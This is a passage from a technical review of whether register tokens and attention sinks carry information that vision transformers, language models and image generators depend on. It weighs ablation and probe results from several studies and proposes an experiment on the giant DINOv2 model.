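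The content of registers may matter more for unusual images. Yellapragada, Thopalli and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Registers in Vision Transformers for Robust Adaptation*, trained two kinds of classifier on ordinary ImageNet photographs, one using [CLS] and the average patch and the other using [CLS] and the average register. They then tested both on three harder collections made up of sketches, artistic renditions, and photographs chosen because they fool classifiers. In the base, large and giant models, the version with registers was 0.4 to 0.9 points worse on ordinary ImageNet but 1.0 to 3.7 points better on the harder collections. In the giant model, accuracy on the photographs that fool classifiers was 78.1% with registers and 75.4% with patches.

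This is decent evidence that register content can be useful to a classifier that reads it, although part of the gain could come from leaving out the average patch, since Yellapragada and colleagues don't report a classifier that uses [CLS] alone. It is only weak evidence about routing, because a classifier that reads registers directly gives them a path to the output that the original model doesn't have. If anything, registers can improve on [CLS] only by making some information easier to read, which suggests that [CLS] hadn't fully taken it in.

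### Registers added after training

Jiang and colleagues showed that a model doesn't need to be trained with registers to benefit from one. They studied OpenCLIP and DINOv2 models with no registers and traced the high-norm outlier patches to a small set of neurons in the MLPs. In layer 6 of a base-sized OpenCLIP model, fewer than ten neurons were consistently very active at the outliers. To move an outlier, they copied the highest activation of each neuron in the set to the position they wanted and set that neuron's activation to zero everywhere else.

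They then added an extra token, starting as a vector of zeros, and moved the outliers into it. These are the results for DINOv2-L, where object discovery means locating objects without labels on Pascal VOC 2007:

| Model | ImageNet | ADE20k | Object discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| No registers | 86.3% | 48.2 | 32.2% |
| Four trained registers | 86.7% | 49.1 | 56.2% |
| One register added after training | 86.3% | 49.1 | 53.8% |

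The added register also cleaned up the attention maps. When Jiang and colleagues set the same neurons to zero without moving their activations elsewhere, OpenCLIP's ImageNet accuracy fell by about 20%. The model evidently needs the high-norm state, but the register can hold it instead of the image patches.

Parodi and colleagues cite this work as a sign that register content may not be critical. That inference is weak, because the trained network still fills an untrained register with information about the image. By the end of the network, a probe on the added token classified ImageNet photographs with 84.5% accuracy, slightly better than a probe on a trained register. The register didn't need a learned starting vector, since starting it from zeros, random numbers or the average patch gave probe accuracies of 84.5% or 84.6%.

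Jiang and colleagues also tested what registers supply by merging the four trained registers of DINOv2-L into one artificial register, taking the entry with the largest absolute value in each dimension. The vector that this register added to the other tokens had an average cosine similarity of 0.834 with what the original four added. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the main role of registers may be to hold large activations, which fits with Sun and colleagues' account of them as biases, although a similarity of 0.834 leaves a fair amount of the registers' effect unexplained.

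### Which features did the probes learn from?

Parodi and colleagues don't say whether they trained each probe only once, on features from the intact model, or retrained it after each kind of replacement. The choice could change what the large drops after zeroing mean.

Suppose a feature is −1 for cats and 1 for dogs, and a probe separates them at 0. If zeroing the registers adds 3 to every feature, cats are at 2 and dogs at 4, so the old probe classifies them all as dogs. A new probe would separate them at 3 without error. DINOv3's 36.6-point drop might therefore mostly reflect shifted features if the probes were fixed, but if they were retrained, it would mean that much of the class information was gone or harder to read.

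Zeroing the registers improved DINOv3's classification accuracy in some intermediate layers. This hints that the probes were retrained, since an improvement would be surprising for a probe trained only on intact features. On the other hand, zeroing lowered retrieval in the small DINOv2 with registers by only 0.6 points, from a nearly perfect score, while classification fell by 18.9 points. This is what one would expect if the [CLS] features had mostly shifted, so that they still distinguished photographs but no longer suited a probe trained on intact features. Both clues are weak, the second because finding another view of the same photograph is much easier than naming its class.

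Not knowing whether the probes were fixed or new matters much less for the other replacements. Either the features stayed close enough to their old positions for fixed probes to keep working, or they still contained the information for new probes to learn. In both cases, the model produced usable features without the original register content.

Correspondence avoids the problem because it compares patch features directly, without a probe. In the small DINOv3, correspondence scores fell by 21.1 points when the registers were zeroed, but by at most 0.3 when they were replaced with means or noise, or shuffled.

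### How hard a test is shuffling?

Parodi and colleagues use the patch similarities to show that their replacements changed the model's internal states. This is convincing for DINOv2 with registers, where the cosine similarity of 0.952 corresponds to an angle of about 18 degrees. If the vector's length stays the same, that is a change of about 31% of its length, and task performance held up despite it.

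In DINOv3, a cosine of 0.998 corresponds to an angle of less than 4 degrees and a change of about 6%. Because the features changed so little, DINOv3's stable scores are weak evidence of how well the tasks tolerate altered features.

The patches attended to registers from other images throughout the network, yet their final representations changed little. Either DINOv3's registers are similar across images, so that shuffling inserted nearly the same states, or they differ and the patches take up little of the difference. Measuring the similarity between registers from different images would help distinguish these possibilities, but both count against the idea that patches depend on image-specific information from the registers.

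As with Lappe and Giese's high-norm register, the cosine can also stay high despite a real change if all the features share a large common part. This is plausible in DINOv3, whose patch features vary in unusually few directions. Their median effective rank, an estimate of how many directions an image's patch features occupy, is 4.0 in the small model, compared with 8.7 in DINOv2 with registers and 13.5 without. Whatever changed evidently didn't matter for segmentation or correspondence, but it might for some other use.

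Parodi and colleagues also acknowledge a practical weakness in the shuffling. They exchanged registers only within a batch, so the strength of the test depends on which images were in the batch. Replacing registers with means or matched noise avoids this problem, and it gave the same results.

### Do registers shield the patches from [CLS]?

Parodi and colleagues reject a purely passive role for registers. They argue that registers make the patches independent of [CLS], based on what happens in the small models when they zero [CLS] in every layer:

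| Small model | Correspondence: intact, [CLS] zeroed | Segmentation: intact, [CLS] zeroed |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 72.0%, 56.1% | 70.8, 33.7 |
| DINOv2 with registers | 69.1%, 68.3% | 71.3, 70.7 |
| DINOv3 | 78.9%, 78.2% | 78.5, 78.5 |

In the base models, segmentation fell by 25.9 points without registers and by at most 0.6 with them.

The evidence is strong that patches in the models with registers don't need [CLS] for these tasks. Zeroing [CLS] is the harshest of the replacements, and it had almost no effect on the patches. The first row is weaker evidence because it also relies on zeroing, which Parodi and colleagues themselves say exaggerates how much a model depends on a token's content.

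Without registers, [CLS] may be one of the tokens that absorb unwanted attention, as Fesser and colleagues found in the early layers of the giant DINOv2. Zeroing it would then disturb the patches even if they used no information about the image from [CLS]. Replacing [CLS] with its mean and measuring segmentation would show whether they use such information, but Parodi and colleagues report that replacement only for classification, which was certain to fail. If segmentation held up, registers would merely have taken over from [CLS] as a stable place to attend to. If it failed, the patches in the older model relied on global information from [CLS], and registers removed that reliance.

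The claim that registers compress the patch features is weaker still. It rests on effective ranks from separately trained models, and Parodi and colleagues say they can't tell which of DINOv3's changes caused its especially low rank. Halfway through the network, DINOv2 has a higher effective rank with registers than without them (41.7 versus 32.3), so registers don't compress the features throughout the network.

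### Where content might still matter

All these results come from frozen features on standard tasks. Parodi and colleagues warn that register content might matter when a model generates images or is adapted from a few examples. They also changed the registers in every layer at once, and note that replacing them in one layer or only the last few could reveal dependencies this misses.

Their correspondence test was fairly easy, because both views came from the same photograph. They also used 12,234 pairs from SPair-71k, which pairs different photographs of the same kind of object, so a model might have to match one horse's ear to another's. Knowing what the object is could help more with these pairs. Zeroing the registers lowered the small models' scores on this test by 9.5 points (DINOv2) and 18.8 points (DINOv3), but they report no results on it for replacing the registers with means or noise,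 or for shuffling them.

The evidence on larger models has a more serious gap. Parodi and colleagues tested dense tasks only in small and base models, while Lappe and Giese found the strongest signs of reliance on registers in large and giant ones. Sun and colleagues ran the only replacement test at those larger sizes, and it covers only ImageNet classification.

Both groups also calculated their register means from ImageNet photographs and then classified more ImageNet photographs. The results of Yellapragada and colleagues suggest that sketches and artistic renditions would be a harder test. If fixing the registers to their ImageNet means made [CLS] less accurate on those images, it would be the first case in which the model itself depends on what its registers contain.

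## Does a larger attention share mean greater dependence?

If attention share measured how much a model relies on its registers, the models that attend to them most should also lose the most accuracy when someone interferes with them. Parodi and colleagues measured both the share and the change in accuracy in the same four models. They calculated each share by averaging [CLS]'s last-layer attention weights over heads and 200 images, then adding up the weights on the four registers. The last two columns show the change in classification accuracy, in percentage points.

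| Model | [CLS] attention to registers | After zeroing | After mean-substitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 with registers, S | 17.9% | −18.9 | −0.3 |
| DINOv3, S | 29.1% | −36.6 | +0.1 |
| DINOv2 with registers, B | 25.6% | −19.3 | 0.0 |
| DINOv3, B | 30.6% | −36.5 | +0.1 |

The small models fit the prediction well. DINOv3's registers receive 1.6 times the attention share that DINOv2's do, and zeroing them lowers its accuracy by 1.9 times as much. Parodi and colleagues say the shares parallel the dependence that zeroing reveals.

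The fit is much weaker in the base models, where DINOv3's share is only 1.2 times DINOv2's but its loss is still 1.9 times as large. The prediction does even worse when we compare sizes within a family. From S to B, DINOv2's share rises by 7.7 points but its loss rises by only 0.4. Yet DINOv3-S's share is just 3.5 points above DINOv2-B's, and its loss is almost twice as large. The loss seems to depend on the model family and hardly at all on the share.

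Across all four models, the correlation between attention share and loss is 0.83, but with only four data points, a correlation at least that strong would arise by chance about one time in six. The four models are also two pairs of similar models, so the data points aren't fully independent.

Some of the difference in share also comes from the number of patches rather than the registers. DINOv3 divides the image into 196 patches and DINOv2 into 256, so DINOv3's softmax divides attention among fewer tokens. If DINOv2-S had 196 patches with the same average exponentiated score, its registers' share would rise from 17.9% to about 22%, more than a third of the way to DINOv3's 29.1%.

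For segmentation, a larger attention share goes with a smaller loss from zeroing within each family. From S to B, the share rises in both families, while the loss falls from 9.6 to 8.2 points in DINOv2 and from 30.9 to 23.8 in DINOv3. This test is less direct, because segmentation uses the patch tokens and the table shows only what [CLS] attends to.

The last column shows that all four models perform about as well with average registers as with their own, so these results can't show whether attention share would track dependence on register content in a model that did depend on it. They do show that [CLS] can give registers 30% of its attention even when classification depends little, if at all, on their image-specific content.

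### The same attention with constant registers

A defender of functional routing could reply that the averaged registers changed where [CLS] attends. If [CLS] attended less to them and took the information from the patches instead, the unchanged accuracy would show only that the model has another route for that information.

Parodi and colleagues' measurements of the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the original and altered attention weights count against this. For two sets of weights $P$ and $Q$ with average $M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$, it is

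$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j p_j \log\frac{p_j}{m_j} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j q_j \log\frac{q_j}{m_j}$$

With natural logarithms, the Jensen-Shannon divergence reaches 0.69 if the two sets of weights fall on entirely different tokens. Suppose a head gives 30% of its attention to one register and 70% to one patch. If the register's weight falls to 26% and the patch gains the difference, the divergence is 0.001. It is 0.032 if the register's weight falls to 10%, and 0.117 if it falls to zero.

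Parodi and colleagues calculated the divergence for every head and layer on 1,000 images, then averaged over heads and images. In the last layer of DINOv3-S, the divergence was 0.177 after zeroing but 0.001 after mean-substitution. The base models showed a similar contrast, with values of 0.183 and 0.002 for DINOv3 and 0.232 and 0.009 for DINOv2.

After mean-substitution, the attention weights are nearly the same as before, but the value vectors that [CLS] receives from the registers no longer depend on the image. The attention maps therefore can't show whether the registers are passing on information about the image, which is possible in the intact network but not in the altered one. This is the most direct evidence in the DINO models that attention share doesn't measure the flow of image content.

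The averages could hide larger changes in a few heads or on a few images. But if attention had generally shifted from registers to patches by enough to keep the functional-routing account viable, the divergence would have been much higher than 0.001.

In the base models, the disturbance to attention is also a poor predictor of lost accuracy. Zeroing disturbs DINOv2-B's attention more than DINOv3-B's (0.232 compared with 0.183), yet DINOv2-B loses about half as much accuracy.

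### One register at a time

The four registers don't get equal attention. For the base models, the paper gives the share of the most attended register. The figures for the small models come from *How Register Tokens Reshape Information Flow in Vision Transformers*, an earlier blog post by Parodi, the paper's first author.

| Model | Most attended register | Its share, out of the total for registers | Accuracy lost by zeroing it alone |
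|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 with registers, S | R2 | 16.1% of 17.9% | 4.9 points |
| DINOv3, S | R1 | 21.1% of 29.1% | – |
| DINOv2 with registers, B | R4 | 23.5% of 25.6% | at most 1.1 points |
| DINOv3, B | R1 | 15.4% of 30.6% | 1.1 points |

In DINOv2, the dominant register receives a larger share of attention in the base model than in the small one, but zeroing it harms the base model much less. In DINOv3-B, zeroing R1, the most attended register, causes a loss of 1.1 points, compared with 1.7 for R3, 1.5 for R2 and 0.9 for R4. These losses are too close together to rank with any confidence.

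DINOv3-S is the clearest case. R1 gets almost three-quarters of the attention that [CLS] gives to registers, but a linear probe on R1's final state correctly classifies only 3.0% of images. A probe on R3, which shares the remaining 8% of attention with R2 and R4, correctly classifies 50.1%. Strictly, the probes should use the previous layer's output, because that is what the last layer attends to. Probe accuracy there was 10.7% for R1 and 28.9% for R3, a smaller gap in the same direction.

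R3 also has the larger effect on attention. Zeroing it alone produces a divergence of 0.076 in the last layer, compared with 0.006 to 0.022 for each of the other three. A register with a small attention share can have this effect because zeroing also changes its key, and the effects accumulate over the layers. Parodi and colleagues warn that these figures measure sensitivity to unnatural states. The 0.076 therefore doesn't show that the model uses R3's class information, and the model classifies just as well when R3 and the other registers are set to their averages.

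The post and the paper contradict each other on DINOv2-S. According to the post, R2 has the least class information of the four registers, and probes on the other three reach 61% to 64%, but according to the paper, R2 has the most. The paper is later and deserves more weight, but it gives no probe accuracies for single registers. If the paper is right, the most attended register in DINOv2-S also has the most class information, unlike in DINOv3-S. Because of this conflict, DINOv2-S is poor evidence for either side.

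Zeroing all four registers together does far more damage than zeroing each one separately would suggest. In DINOv2-S, the four separate losses add up to 5.2 points, compared with 18.9 when all four are zeroed together. In DINOv3-S, the figures are 7.0 and 36.6. Parodi takes this to mean that registers work as a coordinated system. A simpler explanation is that they can substitute for each other. After one register is zeroed, the three normal ones can still absorb attention, but zeroing all four leaves no normal registers to do so. This would fit what Fesser and colleagues found about null sinks and would also explain why a register with a large attention share may be individually dispensable.

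### How the interpretation changed

In the post, Parodi already reports the mean-substitution result for classification and concludes that the registers' image-specific content is irrelevant. Yet he calls registers "load-bearing" and advises people to include them in their features. He also describes R1 in DINOv3 as a temporary buffer that processes information and releases it, because its probe accuracy falls from 10.7% to 3.0% in the last layer. That fall shows only that a linear probe can extract less information from R1, and the information may not have moved to other tokens.

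The research is titled "CLS and Register Token Ablations Reveal Asymmetric Information Flow in Vision Transformers" in the post and *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers* in the published paper. Between the post and the paper, Parodi and his co-authors added the tests with matched noise and shuffled registers. They now call the single-register results exploratory and say that differences between registers needn't reflect functional dependence. Both the new tests and the old one support this more cautious position.

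The post misleadingly describes zeroing the tokens at the final layer. Zeroing a register's final state couldn't affect [CLS] or the patches, because no later layer uses it. The post's main results are identical to the paper's, which come from zeroing after every layer, so the wording is probably just imprecise.

### Does attention come before dependence?

Parodi and colleagues also compare the two measures layer by layer in the small models, numbering the layers from 0 to 11. In DINOv2, the share of [CLS] attention going to registers reaches about 20% by layer 6 and stays there. In DINOv3, it keeps rising to about 29% in the last layer. Zeroing the registers starts to hurt classification only at layers 10 and 11. They conclude that attention routing and functional dependence are dissociated, since the attention is in place several layers before the model depends on it.

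This is weak evidence against functional routing, because even in the intact models a probe on [CLS] can hardly read the class before layer 10. In the post, Parodi reports that probe accuracy stays below 6% in DINOv2 and below 14% in DINOv3 up to layer 8, whichever token the probe reads. He calls this near-random. These accuracies are well above chance (0.1%), but they are too low to drop by 18.9 points.

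Suppose [CLS] receives something from the registers in layer 6 that later layers turn into class information a probe can read. A probe at layer 6 would find little with or without the registers, and the damage from zeroing them would first appear around layer 10. This matches the observed pattern, even though the dependence would have begun at layer 6.

One of the paper's own results suggests that registers do affect [CLS] in earlier layers. In DINOv3, zeroing the registers improves classification at some intermediate layers, which would be very unlikely if they had no effect on [CLS] there. Their effect in those layers makes the class slightly harder to read from [CLS].

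In the post, Parodi writes that patches attend to registers before the registers carry meaningful information, but the probes tested only for the 1,000 ImageNet classes. A register could hold information about colour, texture or scene layout that these probes would miss.

Patch correspondence would be a fairer measure for the middle layers, because the intact models do best at it around layers 6 to 8. If zeroing the registers did not impair correspondence there, even though the patches gave the registers a large share of attention, the dissociation between attention share and dependence would be real. Replacing the registers with means in only the middle layers and measuring final accuracy would test whether the model needs their content at that stage.

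### The giant model

The giant DINOv2 with registers is the hardest case to interpret because its registers stand out on a second measure besides attention share. Sun and colleagues found that most of [CLS]'s attention in the last layer goes to register 3, the only token with massive activations. Lappe and Giese then showed that the registers' part of the attention output matches the full output better than the patches' part does. These results probably make it the first DINO model to check for functional routing. Yet when Sun and colleagues fixed all four registers to their means in every layer, ImageNet accuracy stayed at 87.0%.

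The two results may not conflict at all, because constant registers can still dominate Lappe and Giese's comparison if the attention they receive varies between images. If $c_r^{(h)}$ is the constant vector that register $r$ supplies through head $h$, the registers' contribution to [CLS] is

$$\sum_{r=1}^{4}\sum_{h=1}^{24} a_r^{(h)}\, c_r^{(h)}$$

The giant model has 24 heads and four registers, so up to 96 weights can differ from image to image. With that many, the register part could easily arrange images in the same way as the full output. Mean-substitution fixes the vectors but not the weights, so it could leave this contribution almost unchanged. The variation would come mainly from the [CLS] query, and therefore from information that [CLS] already had. Lappe and Giese didn't test whether the registers' value vectors vary too.

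The skip connection, which Lappe and Giese left out of their comparison, could also reconcile the results. Suppose it dominates, as it does in the giant model without registers. If it carries a vector of length 10 and attention adds one of length 1, of which the registers supply 0.8, then the registers dominate the attention output, but removing them completely would change the final state by only about 8% of its length. Sun and colleagues' result also makes it less likely that the registers supplied important content in earlier layers, because their replacement covered those layers too.

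A third possibility is that the 87.0% reflects self-repair, meaning that the model normally uses the registers' content but gets the same information from other tokens when the registers are constant. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, [CLS] had 40 layers in which to collect the missing information from the patches. Lappe and Giese blocked attention in only one layer, after which only the last MLP could respond.

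However, the self-repair that Heimersheim and Nanda describe in language models was only partial. Here it would have to be almost perfect, in a model that was never trained with constant registers. Repair would be easier if the registers held only information already in [CLS] and the patches, but then the model would have little need for the registers' content.

That kind of redundancy is plausible for ordinary ImageNet photographs but less plausible for difficult images, because Yellapragada and colleagues got better results on those in the giant model by reading the registers instead of the average patch. There could therefore be a real dependence that an accuracy of 87.0% on ImageNet does not reveal.

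### Which tokens did the classifier read?

The remaining explanation is that the classifier may have kept its accuracy while the final [CLS] state got worse, because it had other inputs. Sun and colleagues don't say which classifier they used, but the linear classifiers that Meta released with DINOv2 use the average patch token as well as [CLS]. One version also uses [CLS] from each of the last four layers, and three of those four states are computed before the last layer's attention runs.

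Another of their experiments tested masked autoencoders, vision transformers that learn by reconstructing hidden parts of an image. In the versions they used, the classifier reads the average of the patches, which leaves an unused extra token that works like a register. Fixing this token to its means left accuracy unchanged at 82.6%, 85.5% and 86.7% in the three model sizes. Patches can evidently support classification without loss of accuracy when a register-like token is constant, so a classifier that reads them might well hide damage to [CLS].

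Parodi and colleagues avoided this problem by training their probe on [CLS] alone, and they found no loss either. But they tested only small and base models, and Lappe and Giese found that in models of those sizes the patches supply nearly all of what [CLS] needs from the last layer. Neither result covers a classifier that uses only [CLS] in a model where the registers dominate.

### An experiment that would decide

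The decisive test would use the giant DINOv2 with registers and a classifier trained on the intact model's final [CLS] state alone. One run would replace the registers with their means only at the input to the last layer, and another would do so in every layer. In the first run, the researchers would also compare the last layer's attention output for [CLS] before and after the replacement. The explanations predict different results:

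| Explanation | Attention output, last layer only | Accuracy, last layer only | Accuracy, every layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registers supply constant vectors in varying amounts | Hardly changes | No loss | No loss |
| Registers supply image content, but it is redundant or the skip connection outweighs it | Changes | No loss | No loss |
| [CLS] uses the content but can get it elsewhere, given enough layers | Changes | Loss | No loss |
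| [CLS] needs the content, and a classifier that also reads patches hid this | Changes | Loss | Loss |

On present evidence, one of the first two rows is most likely correct, because both explain Lappe and Giese's result and Sun and colleagues' result without requiring a perfect repair or a particular classifier. In either case, the giant model's large attention share would not indicate how much its classification depends on what the registers hold. If the third row were correct, the share would reflect normal use of that content but would not show that the model needs it. The share would be a sign of real dependence only if the fourth row were correct.

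The experiment only requires training the linear classifier, and the model's weights are public. It would be worth repeating with sketches and with photographs chosen to fool classifiers, because the second and fourth rows could look the same if the images are too easy.

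## Do the findings hold in language, multimodal and image-generating models?

Language models rarely have registers, but in most of them the first token in the text attracts even more attention than registers do. Xiao and colleagues described this in 2023, in work on models that process very long streams of text, and named such tokens "attention sinks". According to the survey by Su and colleagues, the first token in LLaMA and similar models often gets the most attention in 98% of heads. It is usually a special token that marks the start of the text, but an ordinary word in first place can also become a sink.

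### What the first token can hold

In these models, a token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens, so the first token can attend only to itself. If the first token is the start marker, its state, key vectors and value vectors in any given layer are the same for every text. It therefore can't collect information about a particular text, however much attention it receives, which rules out functional routing through it. DINO's registers, however, can attend to every patch, so researchers had to test whether the registers' content mattered.

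According to an analysis cited in *BOS Summary* (2026), the sink encodes structured, global information that shapes the output. If the sink is a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) marker, this information must be the same for every input, but other tokens can still take varying amounts of it, as with DINOv2's averaged registers.

A special token at the end of the text, by contrast, carries content the model needs. A prompt to a chat model typically ends with a marker that opens the model's reply, and the model computes the first word of its answer from that marker's final state. The marker must hold information about the question, or every answer would start with the same word. As with [CLS], this is true whatever the marker's share of attention, because the output depends on its final state.

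### Why the sink forms

*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) tested whether the sink comes from softmax's fixed total. It compared ordinary models with models whose attention used the sigmoid function $\sigma$, which turns each score $s_{ij}$ into a number between 0 and 1:

$$o_i = \frac{1}{Z_i}\sum_{j \le i} \sigma(s_{ij})\, v_j$$

With $Z_i = 1$, the weights don't have to sum to one. These models had no sink, and their validation loss was comparable to ordinary models'. When $Z_i$ was the sum of the sigmoid weights, the weights again summed to one and the sink returned. This is strong evidence that the fixed total matters. But as with training DINOv3 without registers, it doesn't show that a model trained with a sink could lose it.

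Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues argue in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) that the sink protects a model from over-mixing. Every layer mixes information between tokens, and too much mixing makes the tokens' states alike. They report that context length, the number of layers and the way training texts are packed together all influence the sink.

Suppose two tokens have states 4 and 6, and each layer adds their average to both. After five layers, the states are 159 and 161, a difference of about 1% of their average. If a sink with a zero value vector takes 90% of the attention, each layer adds only a tenth of the average. After five layers, the states are about 7.1 and 9.1, and the difference is still 25% of their average.

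On this account, the sink is useful even though it carries no content. Removing it would shift attention to ordinary tokens and increase mixing, so the model would depend on it. Fesser and colleagues found the same for null sinks in vision transformers.

### Which heads can a model lose?

If attending to the first token switches a head off, heads that do so heavily should be safe to remove. Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, checked this in 14 language models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. For each input, they scored every head in one of 12 ways, set the outputs of the heads that passed a threshold to zero, and measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. The two most important scores were the average attention to the first token and the average length of the head's output:

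$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_{i1} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert o_i \rVert$$

They usually divided the second by its average over the heads in the same layer.

The two scores can give conflicting results. A head that gives 90% of its attention to a first token with a zero value vector, and 10% to a token whose value vector has length 10, adds a vector of length 1. A head that spreads its attention over value vectors of length 0.1 adds a vector of length at most 0.1. The first head looks inactive from its attention weights, but the vector it adds is at least ten times as long.

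The table shows the largest share of heads that they could zero while keeping accuracy within 1% of the original.

| Model | Chosen by attention to the first token | Chosen by the best other score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.6% | 17.1% |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 1.5% | 19.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.3% | 7.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 11.0% | 9.9% |
| Average of all 14 models | 4.6% | 12.2% |

The comparison is somewhat biased against attention, because the last column uses whichever of 11 scores worked best for each model. But one of these scores, output length relative to the rest of the layer, was the best in 8 of the 14 models and among the top three in 13.

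The four OLMo-2 models also widen the gap. On MMLU, 85% of heads in OLMo-2-7B-Instruct put less than 7.7% of their attention on the first token, so there were few first-token sinks. Without these four models, the averages are 5.9% and 10.3%, and output length still looks like the better guide.

This experiment tests the second of the four claims, that a source adds something to the output, but for whole heads rather than single tokens. The result agrees with the evidence from vision that attention weights alone don't show how much reaches the next layer. The evidence is also fairly clean. Zeroing a register is hard to interpret because the unnatural state it creates can do damage of its own, but zeroing an output that is already small changes little and avoids most of that damage.

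### Do massive activations always act as biases?

Sun and colleagues based their account of massive activations as fixed but essential biases mainly on two LLaMA2 models. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated the test on 17 language models. They changed the activations in the layer where these first appear, and took the means from 100 samples of a different text collection, separately for first tokens and later ones. These are some of the perplexities on WikiText, with the start marker included:

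| Model | Unchanged | Set to zero | Set to their means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26 million | 4.99 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 7.26 | 18,441 | 7.26 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.05 | 101.73 | 8.05 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| OPT-6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 | 10.99 |

Replacing the values with their means did almost no harm in any model, while replacing them with zeros did anywhere from no damage to enormous damage. The damage from zeros differed greatly even between two sizes of Gemma-2, and Owen and colleagues found no clear predictor of which models would be harmed. The claim that these values are fixed therefore generalises well, but not the claim that they are essential.

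Replacing massive activations with their means shows little when they occur only on a start marker. They are identical there for every text, so the replacement can't do harm. The test is more informative where these activations also occur on later tokens. In Falcon-7B they can occur on ordinary words such as "polished" or "cold", and replacing them with their means did no harm there either.

Of the four claims, this result agrees with the register findings on content, but only partly on presence. Zeroing registers hurt every DINO model that Parodi and colleagues tested, whereas OPT-6.7B doesn't need its massive activations. However, Owen and colleagues changed only a few entries in each state, so other tokens could still attend to the altered token.

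They also tested whether a model needs massive activations to form a sink. Giving every head an extra learned key and value vector, as Sun and colleagues had done, again reduced the massive activations in GPT-2, but the model did worse on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. The method didn't work in a LLaMA model with a billion parameters, where the largest activation rose from 1,416 to 1,512 and attention returned to the start marker after layer 6.

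Replacing the normalisation layers of the same LLaMA model with a simpler function cut the largest activation to 47. Attention still concentrated on a few tokens, though less strongly. So in language models, as in DINOv2-L, heavy attention and extreme activations do not always occur together.

### Sinks in image generators

Stable Diffusion 3 (SD3) makes an image from random noise by removing the noise in steps. Its transformer lets tokens from the prompt and tokens for the image attend to one another. Wu and Summa (2026), in *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers*, looked for sinks separately in each head at each step, by averaging the attention that each token j receives from all N tokens:

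$$m_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_{ij}$$

The sinks are the k tokens with the largest $m_j$. In layer 12, the top sink received 9.5% of the attention on average, about 400 times an even share in a sequence of more than 4,200 tokens. Almost all of these sinks (47,999 of 48,000) were in the prompt. Wu and Summa didn't establish whether the sinks were padding, structural markers or real words, so some may not be special tokens.

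They blocked attention to the sinks while generating images for 553 prompts, and compared each image with one made from the same prompt and noise. CLIP-T measures how well an image matches its prompt, and typical scores here are about 0.33. HPS-v2 is a model trained to predict which images people prefer. LPIPS measures how different two images look and is 0 for identical images.

| Attention blocked | Change in CLIP-T | Change in HPS-v2 | LPIPS |
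|---|---|---|---|
| Top sink, layer 12 | −0.0005 | +0.0003 | 0.189 |
| Top sink, layers 6, 12 and 18 | +0.0009 | +0.0001 | 0.242 |
| Top five sinks, layer 12 | +0.0011 | −0.0020 | 0.314 |

All the CLIP-T changes are below 0.002, the threshold Wu and Summa had set for a difference that matters. The match between image and prompt evidently doesn't depend on attention to the sinks in these layers. A smaller test on SDXL, an image generator with a different design, gave the same result.

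Blocking the sinks changed the images considerably, with an FID (a measure of the distance between two sets of images) of 432 to 996, compared with 115 when only the random noise changed. Wu and Summa interpret this as a harmless shift to other images the model could have made. They may be right, but they didn't ask people to judge the images, and CLIP-T could miss a loss of detail or realism. When they blocked the top 10 or 50 sinks in all heads, HPS-v2 fell by 0.005 and 0.020 more, respectively, than when they blocked random tokens.

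Wu and Summa also conclude that sinks carry structured information about how the image develops, because blocking a sink in all heads changed the image over six times as much as blocking a random token (LPIPS of 0.347 and 0.053). This doesn't follow, because a random token gets a tiny share of the attention, so blocking it moves far less weight to other tokens. The control has the same weakness as zeroing four random patches in DINO.

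In the second part of the study, Wu and Summa left the attention scores alone and replaced the sinks' value vectors with zeros, with the average value vector of the other tokens, or with a blend of the original and the average. They report no significant change in quality for any of these, but the evidence is weak for two reasons. First, they used only 32 prompts. In the matching test on attention scores, that number gave a 95% interval for CLIP-T of −0.0034 to +0.0025, which is wider than their own margin of 0.002. Second, their check that this set of tests worked measured attention to the first position, which is almost never the real sink in SD3.

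The study tests presence dependence in one to three layers and finds none in how well images match the prompt. Zeroing registers in DINO had a different effect, but Parodi and colleagues intervened after every layer. Content dependence remains untested, because nobody replaced a sink's value vector with its own average over many prompts or with one from a different prompt. Using a vector from a different prompt would be especially informative here, since a token in the prompt could easily carry information about what to draw.

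### Visual sinks in models that answer questions

*Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (Zhang, Martin and colleagues, 2026) studied ten vision-language models (VLMs) broadly like LLaVA-1.5, using questions about small details in large photographs. It defines a visual sink as an image token that lies outside the object the question is about and gets at least 100 times the attention it would get if the question's attention to the image were spread evenly. These tokens occupy image positions, so they resemble DINOv2's outlier patches more than its registers.

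Seven of the ten models had strong visual sinks, and whether a model has them seems to depend largely on its language model. InternVL3-8B and InternVL3.5-8B share a vision encoder but use different language models. Visual sinks receive 2% of the attention within the image in InternVL3-8B and 24% in InternVL3.5-8B.

The direction of an image token's key makes it a sink. Once the average image key had been subtracted, the visual sinks' keys in all seven models pointed towards the key of the text sink, the text token that gets the most attention from the question. In the four models that have strong visual sinks and whose layers can all attend to the whole prompt, giving eight random image tokens the text sink's key raised their share of attention within the image from almost nothing to between 91% and 97%.

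Zhang and colleagues then removed the sinks by changing only this part of their keys. If $\hat{u}$ is the direction of the text sink's key, each sink's key becomes

$$k_j - \left(\langle k_j, \hat{u}\rangle - \operatorname{median}_{j'} \langle k_{j'}, \hat{u}\rangle\right)\hat{u}$$

where the median is over all image tokens. The queries and value vectors stay the same. In the table, the second and third columns describe the intact model in the layer where the sinks are strongest, and the last three give the effect of the edit.

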